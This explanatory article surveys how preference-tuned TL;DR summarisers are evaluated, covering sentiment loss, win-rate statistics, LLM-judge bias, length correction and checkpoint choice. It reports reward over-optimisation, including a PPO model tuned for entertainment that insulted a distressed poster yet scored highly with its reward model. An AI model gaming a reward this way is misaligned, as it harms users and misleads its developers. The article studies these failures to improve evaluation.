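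Shortening a text can obscure its tone even without preference tuning. Krasitskii et al. (2026), in *Multilingual sentiment analysis of summarized texts*, summarised film reviews, social media posts and similar texts with older methods, then used classifiers to label the full texts and summaries as positive or negative. For English, accuracy fell from 92.1% on the full texts to 88.5% on summaries made of copied sentences. For Finnish and Arabic, the losses were 8–12%. Only a comparison with a supervised summariser in the same language can separate this effect from that of preference tuning.

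### What a change in variance can hide

Even a correct variance can't show whether a particular summary kept its poster's feelings. For example, four posts could have sentiment scores of −0.8, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive).

| Summaries | Scores | Variance | Average change per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | −0.8, −0.4, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Half as strong | −0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
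| Feelings reversed | 0.8, 0.4, −0.4, −0.8 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| All equally unhappy | −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The reversed summaries get every feeling wrong but have the same variance as the faithful ones. The equally unhappy summaries have no variance, although none of them is neutral. The over-optimised summaries of 2020 might look much like the equally unhappy ones, since they all ended with a similar plea.

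Krasitskii and colleagues also measured how far the sentiment of the summaries differed from that of the source texts, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It rose from 0.082 for the supervised model to 0.145 after PPO. Their description suggests that they calculated it for each post and then averaged the results. If so, it is better evidence than the variance, because it would increase if a summary reversed the feeling in a post. But it would also increase if a summary exaggerated that feeling, so the rise doesn't by itself mean that the summaries became neutral.

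A score that runs from negative to positive is also a poor measure of mixed feelings. "Nervous and excited" combines a negative feeling with a positive one, and a classifier may rate the phrase as neutral. A summary that kept only "nervous" would then score as more emotional while telling the reader less. The study probably left out many such posts because it selected posts with a clear tone.

### Tuning for empathy

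If preference tuning flattens emotion because the labels undervalue it, labels that reward emotion should help. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tried such labels on TL;DR in *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment*, where empathy was one of several artificial preferences. They asked GPT-3.5 to play a reader who likes "more empathetic expression" and to choose the summary that better conveyed the emotions in the post. They then used its choices to train a small network that steers GPT-J.

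GPT-3.5 also judged the results against the posters' own TL;DRs. The win rate, averaged over five preferences including helpfulness and entertainment, rose from 46.7% to 56.0%. The four examples in the paper are less encouraging about empathy.

| Post | Before tuning for empathy | After | GPT-3.5's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager catches his married father on a video call with another woman | "I'm freaking out" | Names no feeling before the length limit | Tuned summary |
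| Poster can't get over an abusive ex | "stuck feeling uncomfortable around men" | Keeps this and adds "I just can't seem to" move past it | Poster's TL;DR |
| Student's private story spreads round the school | "she is in a mood with me" | Adds that she "was not happy" and won't speak to him | Tuned summary |
| Poster is dumped on Valentine's Day, far from home | "I have no idea what to do" | "no money, no ride, and no idea" | Poster's TL;DR |

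In the first example, tuning for empathy replaced the only direct statement of the teenager's feelings with details of what he was doing at the time. GPT-3.5's assessment was still positive, describing the summary as conveying "emotional turmoil and shock". In the last example, GPT-3.5 described the poster's TL;DR as highlighting "emotional distress", but that TL;DR contains only a request for advice and ways to pass the time. The summary that mentioned the poster's "stress and anxiety" came from the model tuned to be harmless. For the student's post, GPT-3.5's explanation was that the tuned summary conveyed the emotions better by "providing more detail and context".

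GPT-3.5, which also supplied the training labels, seems to have partly confused emotion with detail. Four examples can't show how often this happened, and a newer judge might do better, but a rising win rate on such a test is weak evidence that the summaries convey more of what posters felt.

Rewarding a tone can also go badly wrong, as Zhang and colleagues found when they used PPO to make summaries more entertaining. When one poster wondered whether therapy would help and whether to tell their parents about it, the tuned model repeatedly insulted the poster in the first person until it reached the length limit. The reward model gave this text 7.75 points and the poster's own TL;DR 0.90. GPT-3.5, whose labels defined the preference, rejected the text as "dismissive of the poster's feelings".

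## How the failures are measured and what win rates miss

We know about GPT-3.5's negative comment on that insulting summary only because Zhang and colleagues printed it. Most studies report only a win rate, which can be high even if the model sometimes repeats itself or contradicts the post.

### How researchers produce a win rate

Many TL;DR studies calculate win rates as Rafailov and colleagues did in the 2023 DPO paper. They had each model summarise posts from the test split, then showed GPT-4 each post with two summaries in random order, one by the model and one by a person. GPT-4 wrote a sentence comparing the two and chose one. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose the model's summary.

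Each part of this procedure affects the result. The PPO model in that paper won 57% of comparisons at temperature 0, but at high temperatures it could do as badly as the base GPT-J model. The DPO model won only 36% of comparisons when the texts were news articles. In their 2024 scaling study, Rafailov and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, allowed up to 512 tokens and used a later GPT-4 as judge. The SamPO experiments also used 256 posts, but at temperature 0, so the two sets of win rates aren't comparable.

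Win rates depend even more on the opponent. DPO won about 61% of comparisons in both the DPO paper and the SamPO experiments, but the DPO paper compared it with human-written summaries and the SamPO experiments compared it with a supervised model. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) compared one DPO summariser on 694 posts with the summaries that people had chosen and with the model before preference tuning, which had learned to follow general instructions but not to imitate TL;DRs. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) used stronger opponents, comparing a small PaLM 2 model with a larger PaLM 2 model and with GPT-4 on 1,000 posts.

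| Study | Opponent | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Human-written summaries | About 61% |
| Lu, Chan and colleagues | Summaries that people had chosen | 88.3% |
| Same | The starting model | 54.4% |
| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* | PaLM 2-L | 16.9% |
| Same | GPT-4 | 4.0% |

The 88.3% win rate is little evidence of what preference tuning achieved. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two results from Lu, Chan and colleagues imply that the starting model would already have beaten the human-chosen summaries about 86% of the time. When they trained with another loss, PFL, the model's summaries beat the human-chosen ones 80% of the time but beat the starting model's only 44% of the time. By the judge's preferences, training had made the model worse, which a comparison with the human-chosen summaries alone would not have shown.

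A win rate against human summaries shows whether a model writes better summaries than Reddit users. To find out whether preference tuning helped, researchers have to compare the tuned model with the supervised one. If they started from a general chat model, they also need to compare the tuned model with that one, because the whole training run may not have improved on it.

Win rates can also miss failures when the opponent is very strong, because a summary that would have lost anyway can start looping without changing the result. Against GPT-4, the supervised PaLM 2 model won 3.8% of comparisons and the DPO model 4.0%. The same study also reports the judge's average probability of preferring each model, which does distinguish a narrow loss from a heavy one. Against PaLM 2-L, DPO raised the ordinary win rate from 16.2% to 16.9% while the average probability fell from 41.1% to 40.9%, though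 both changes are too small to mean much.

### What 256 posts can show

If a model's true win rate is $p$, the standard error of its measured win rate on $N$ posts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

Near 50%, the standard error of a win rate is 3.1 points for 256 posts and 5 points for 100. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) used 100 posts to compare DPO with a variant that requires a larger margin when people rated one summary much higher than the other. At five temperatures from 0 to 1, the variant beat DPO 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. A single true rate of about 54% would often produce this much variation, so the 62% may be partly due to chance.

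Rare failures are harder still to detect. If a model loops on a share $q$ of posts, the chance that a sample of $N$ posts contains no loop is $(1-q)^N$. With a failure rate of 1% and 256 posts, this chance is $0.99^{256}$, or about 7.6%. The sample will probably include at least one loop, but the loops will barely affect the win rate. If the summaries would otherwise have won half their comparisons and the loops make them lose every time, the win rate falls by half a percentage point, about a sixth of the standard error.

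Researchers would need about 40,000 comparisons for a half-point drop in win rate to equal two standard errors. Reading summaries requires far fewer examples, since 298 posts give them a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects 1% of outputs at least once. If they find no failures in 256 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

### What the judge prefers

More comparisons don't correct a judge's bias. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did when the prompt asked only which one better summarised the most important points. That is a serious flaw when the models being judged may repeat themselves, so the researchers added the instructions about irrelevant details and concision that the SamPO study later reused.

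They tested both prompts against human judgements. In each comparison, the opponent was the PPO model at temperature 0.

| | DPO, temperature 0.25 | Supervised model, temperature 0.25 | PPO, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responses | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
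| GPT-4 agrees with people, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4 agrees with people, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| People agree with each other | 65% | – | 87% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 preferred PPO's summaries to DPO's. With the concise prompt, it preferred DPO's, as people did. But the concise prompt did not make GPT-4 agree with people more often on individual summaries. For DPO, agreement fell from 70% to 67%.

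A judge's win rate can match people's even when the judge disagrees with them on many posts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose people prefer one model on 58 of 100 posts. A judge that wrongly rejects it on 16 of those posts and wrongly prefers it on 16 others also gives it a 58% win rate, despite disagreeing with people on 32 posts. A judge can therefore rank models well and still be unreliable for identifying which summaries are bad.

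In the middle column, people preferred the PPO model's summaries to the supervised model's 57% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred them 68% of the time, even with the concise prompt. GPT-4 overstated the benefit of preference tuning here, and it may do so in other comparisons with a supervised model.

Researchers have kept using the 2023 prompt wording after changing the judge. Lu, Chan and colleagues used it, and *C2-DPO* (2025) used part of it with Claude. But the agreement figures were measured with only one version of GPT-4, so anyone who uses the prompt with a different judge needs to check it against human judgments again.

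### Correcting for length

A length-controlled win rate is an estimate of how often the model would win if both summaries had the same length. The usual method fits a regression to the judge's choices. In simplified form,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})} = a + b\,\ell,$$

where $\ell$ is a scaled difference in length between the two summaries, $b$ measures how much length affects the choice, and $a$ captures everything else. Setting $\ell$ to zero gives a length-controlled win rate of $\sigma(a)$. Stiennon and colleagues made a similar correction in 2020.

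Lu, Chan and colleagues report both figures for TL;DR. SLiC is a method like DPO, but it stops widening the gap between two summaries once that gap is large enough.

| Method | Against human-chosen summaries | Length-controlled | Against the starting model | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 88.3% | 82.8% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| SLiC | 83.0% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 54.1% |

Correcting for length lowers SLiC's win rate against human-written summaries by 20 points, but DPO's by only five. It barely changes either method's result against the starting model, probably because the summaries being compared were closer in length. Some of the corrected figures may be unreliable. Two other methods in the study have length-controlled win rates of exactly 50.0% against the starting model, although one of them had an ordinary win rate of 46.0%. That looks more like a problem with the regression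 than a real tie.

The regression also assumes that length has the same effect in every comparison, so it treats an extra sentence that explains the poster's dilemma the same as one that repeats an earlier sentence. If a model's summaries are almost always longer than its opponent's, the estimate for equal lengths is based on very few comparisons between summaries of similar length.

A simpler approach is to count every summary over a set length as a loss. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) did this on TL;DR with GPT-4o as judge, and its method beat SamPO, the best alternative, by 8.6 points. The rule catches long repetitive loops, but it also penalises accurate long summaries. Without knowing the share of summaries over the limit, readers can't tell how much of the 8.6-point lead came from better writing.

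Judges' preference for longer answers still affects recent work. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when models were trained on general instructions over repeated rounds, their answers grew to between 2,400 and 3,300 tokens by the third round, while their length-controlled win rates, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, stalled. The ordinary win rate would have been a poor guide to progress. These were chat answers, so the lengths don't carry over to Reddit summaries.

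### A direct measure for each failure

Loops are the easiest failure to count. For runs of $n$ consecutive words, or n-grams, the repetition rate of a summary $y$ is

$$\mathrm{rep}_n(y) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams in } y}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams in } y}.$$

The repetition rate is 0 when nothing repeats and approaches 1 in a long loop. One baseline in the DPO paper, which lowered the probability of rejected summaries without DPO's weighting, filled its output with the word "when" and would score close to 1. Reporting the share of summaries that reach the length limit without an end token also helps. The repetition rate can miss a fact restated in new words, and a long copied summary can hit the limit without looping. Researchers can pool the summaries before counting to catch phrases that recur across them, such as "pls" in the 2020 summaries.

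Evaluation code can also hide loops. Lu, Chan and colleagues cut every summary at the first line break "to avoid nonsensical generations", so the judge never received any loop that began on a new line.

Over-condensation needs two measures, the compression ratio and coverage:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{\text{words in summary}}{\text{words in post}}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{key points in summary}}{\text{key points in post}}.$$

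Compression alone can't show whether the missing words mattered. Coverage of a post's key points depends on who lists them, and a model can get a perfect coverage score by copying the whole post. Whoever lists the key points has to do so before seeing any summaries, or the summaries will influence the list.

To find contradictions, a person or an entailment model splits each summary into claims and marks each one as supported by the post, contradicted by it, or neither. The most useful result is the share of summaries with at least one contradicted claim, because an average over all claims makes a single serious error look minor. Like an entailment reward, this check misses omissions. Developers who used an entailment model as a training reward need a different one for evaluation, because the summariser may have learned to exploit the first model's mistakes.

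For emotion, a classifier can score the sentiment of each post and its summary from −1 to 1. With $s$ for the score and $N$ for the number of posts, the average change is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|s(y_i)-s(x_i)\big|.$$

This average detected the reversed feelings in the earlier four-post example, which the variance missed. It can still miss mixed feelings, and it doesn't measure what caused the feelings. Listing the feelings in each post and their causes takes longer but avoids both problems.

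### One invented post and three invented summaries

The following post is invented and has 45 words:

> My flatmate is moving out in May. We didn't fall out; she got a job abroad. I'm happy for her but dreading living alone, and I can't afford the rent by myself. Should I find a new flatmate or move back in with my dad?

Its key points are the flatmate's departure, the job abroad, the rent, and the choice between a new flatmate and the father's home. The three summaries are also invented:

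- **Loop:** "My flatmate is moving out and I can't afford the rent. I can't afford the rent. I can't afford the rent. I can't afford the rent."
- **Fragment:** "Flatmate leaving. What now?"
- **False:** "Fell out with my flatmate, who is moving out in May. Dreading living alone and can't afford the rent. New flatmate, or back to my dad's?"

Suppose the loop ended only because it reached the length limit, and that a classifier scored the sentiment of the post at −0.2 and of the summaries at −0.6, 0 and −0.7.

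| Measure | Loop | Fragment | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated 3-grams | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Reached the length limit | Yes | No | No |
| Compression ratio | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Key points covered | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Contradicted claims | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Change in sentiment | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Feelings kept, with their causes | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Only 11 of the loop's 24 three-word runs are distinct, so its repetition rate is $1 - 11/24$, or 54%. The loop and the false summary both have 26 words, so their compression ratios are the same. The fragment's question doesn't count as covering the choice, because a stranger couldn't tell what the options are.

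The false summary reads best and covers the most, so a judge that favours the important points in few words might well choose it. Only the claim check shows that the poster and the flatmate never fell out. The sentiment score is also misleading, because the fragment has the smallest change only because happiness and dread nearly cancel out in the post, so a summary with no feelings gets a similar score.

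### Choosing a checkpoint

Over-optimisation develops during training, so developers can often avoid it by saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals and choosing an earlier one. One checkpoint per epoch, or pass through the data, may not be enough. In the scaling study by Rafailov and colleagues, DPO models with a weak constraint usually reached their best win rate after about a quarter of the first epoch, then got worse as their KL divergence kept rising.

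Training statistics don't show when to stop training. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor DPO's accuracy at ranking preference pairs predicted the win rate. The probability of chosen summaries is also a poor signal, because it starts to fall while win rates are still rising.

Developers therefore need to generate summaries at each checkpoint and apply the direct measures to them, with the supervised model as the baseline. The numbers below are invented and assume 500 posts.

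| Share of epoch | KL divergence | Win rate against supervised model | Summaries with loops | Summaries with contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – | 2 | 21 |
| 25% | 6 | 59% | 2 | 20 |
| 50% | 13 | 61% | 5 | 24 |
| 75% | 24 | 60% | 14 | 37 |
| 100% | 38 | 56% | 22 | 45 |

The checkpoint at 50% has the highest win rate, but its two-point lead is smaller than the standard error of 2.2 points. The 25% checkpoint is the better choice because it has a much lower KL divergence and no more errors than the supervised model. By 75%, loops are seven times as common as before tuning, but the win rate has hardly moved, so a developer who waited for it to fall would have stopped too late.

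Picking the checkpoint with the highest win rate also makes the result look better than it is. If five checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest of five win rates on 256 posts would be about 3.6 points too high on average. Using the same posts for every checkpoint reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, so developers should measure the final win rate and error counts on posts they didn't use to choose the checkpoint.
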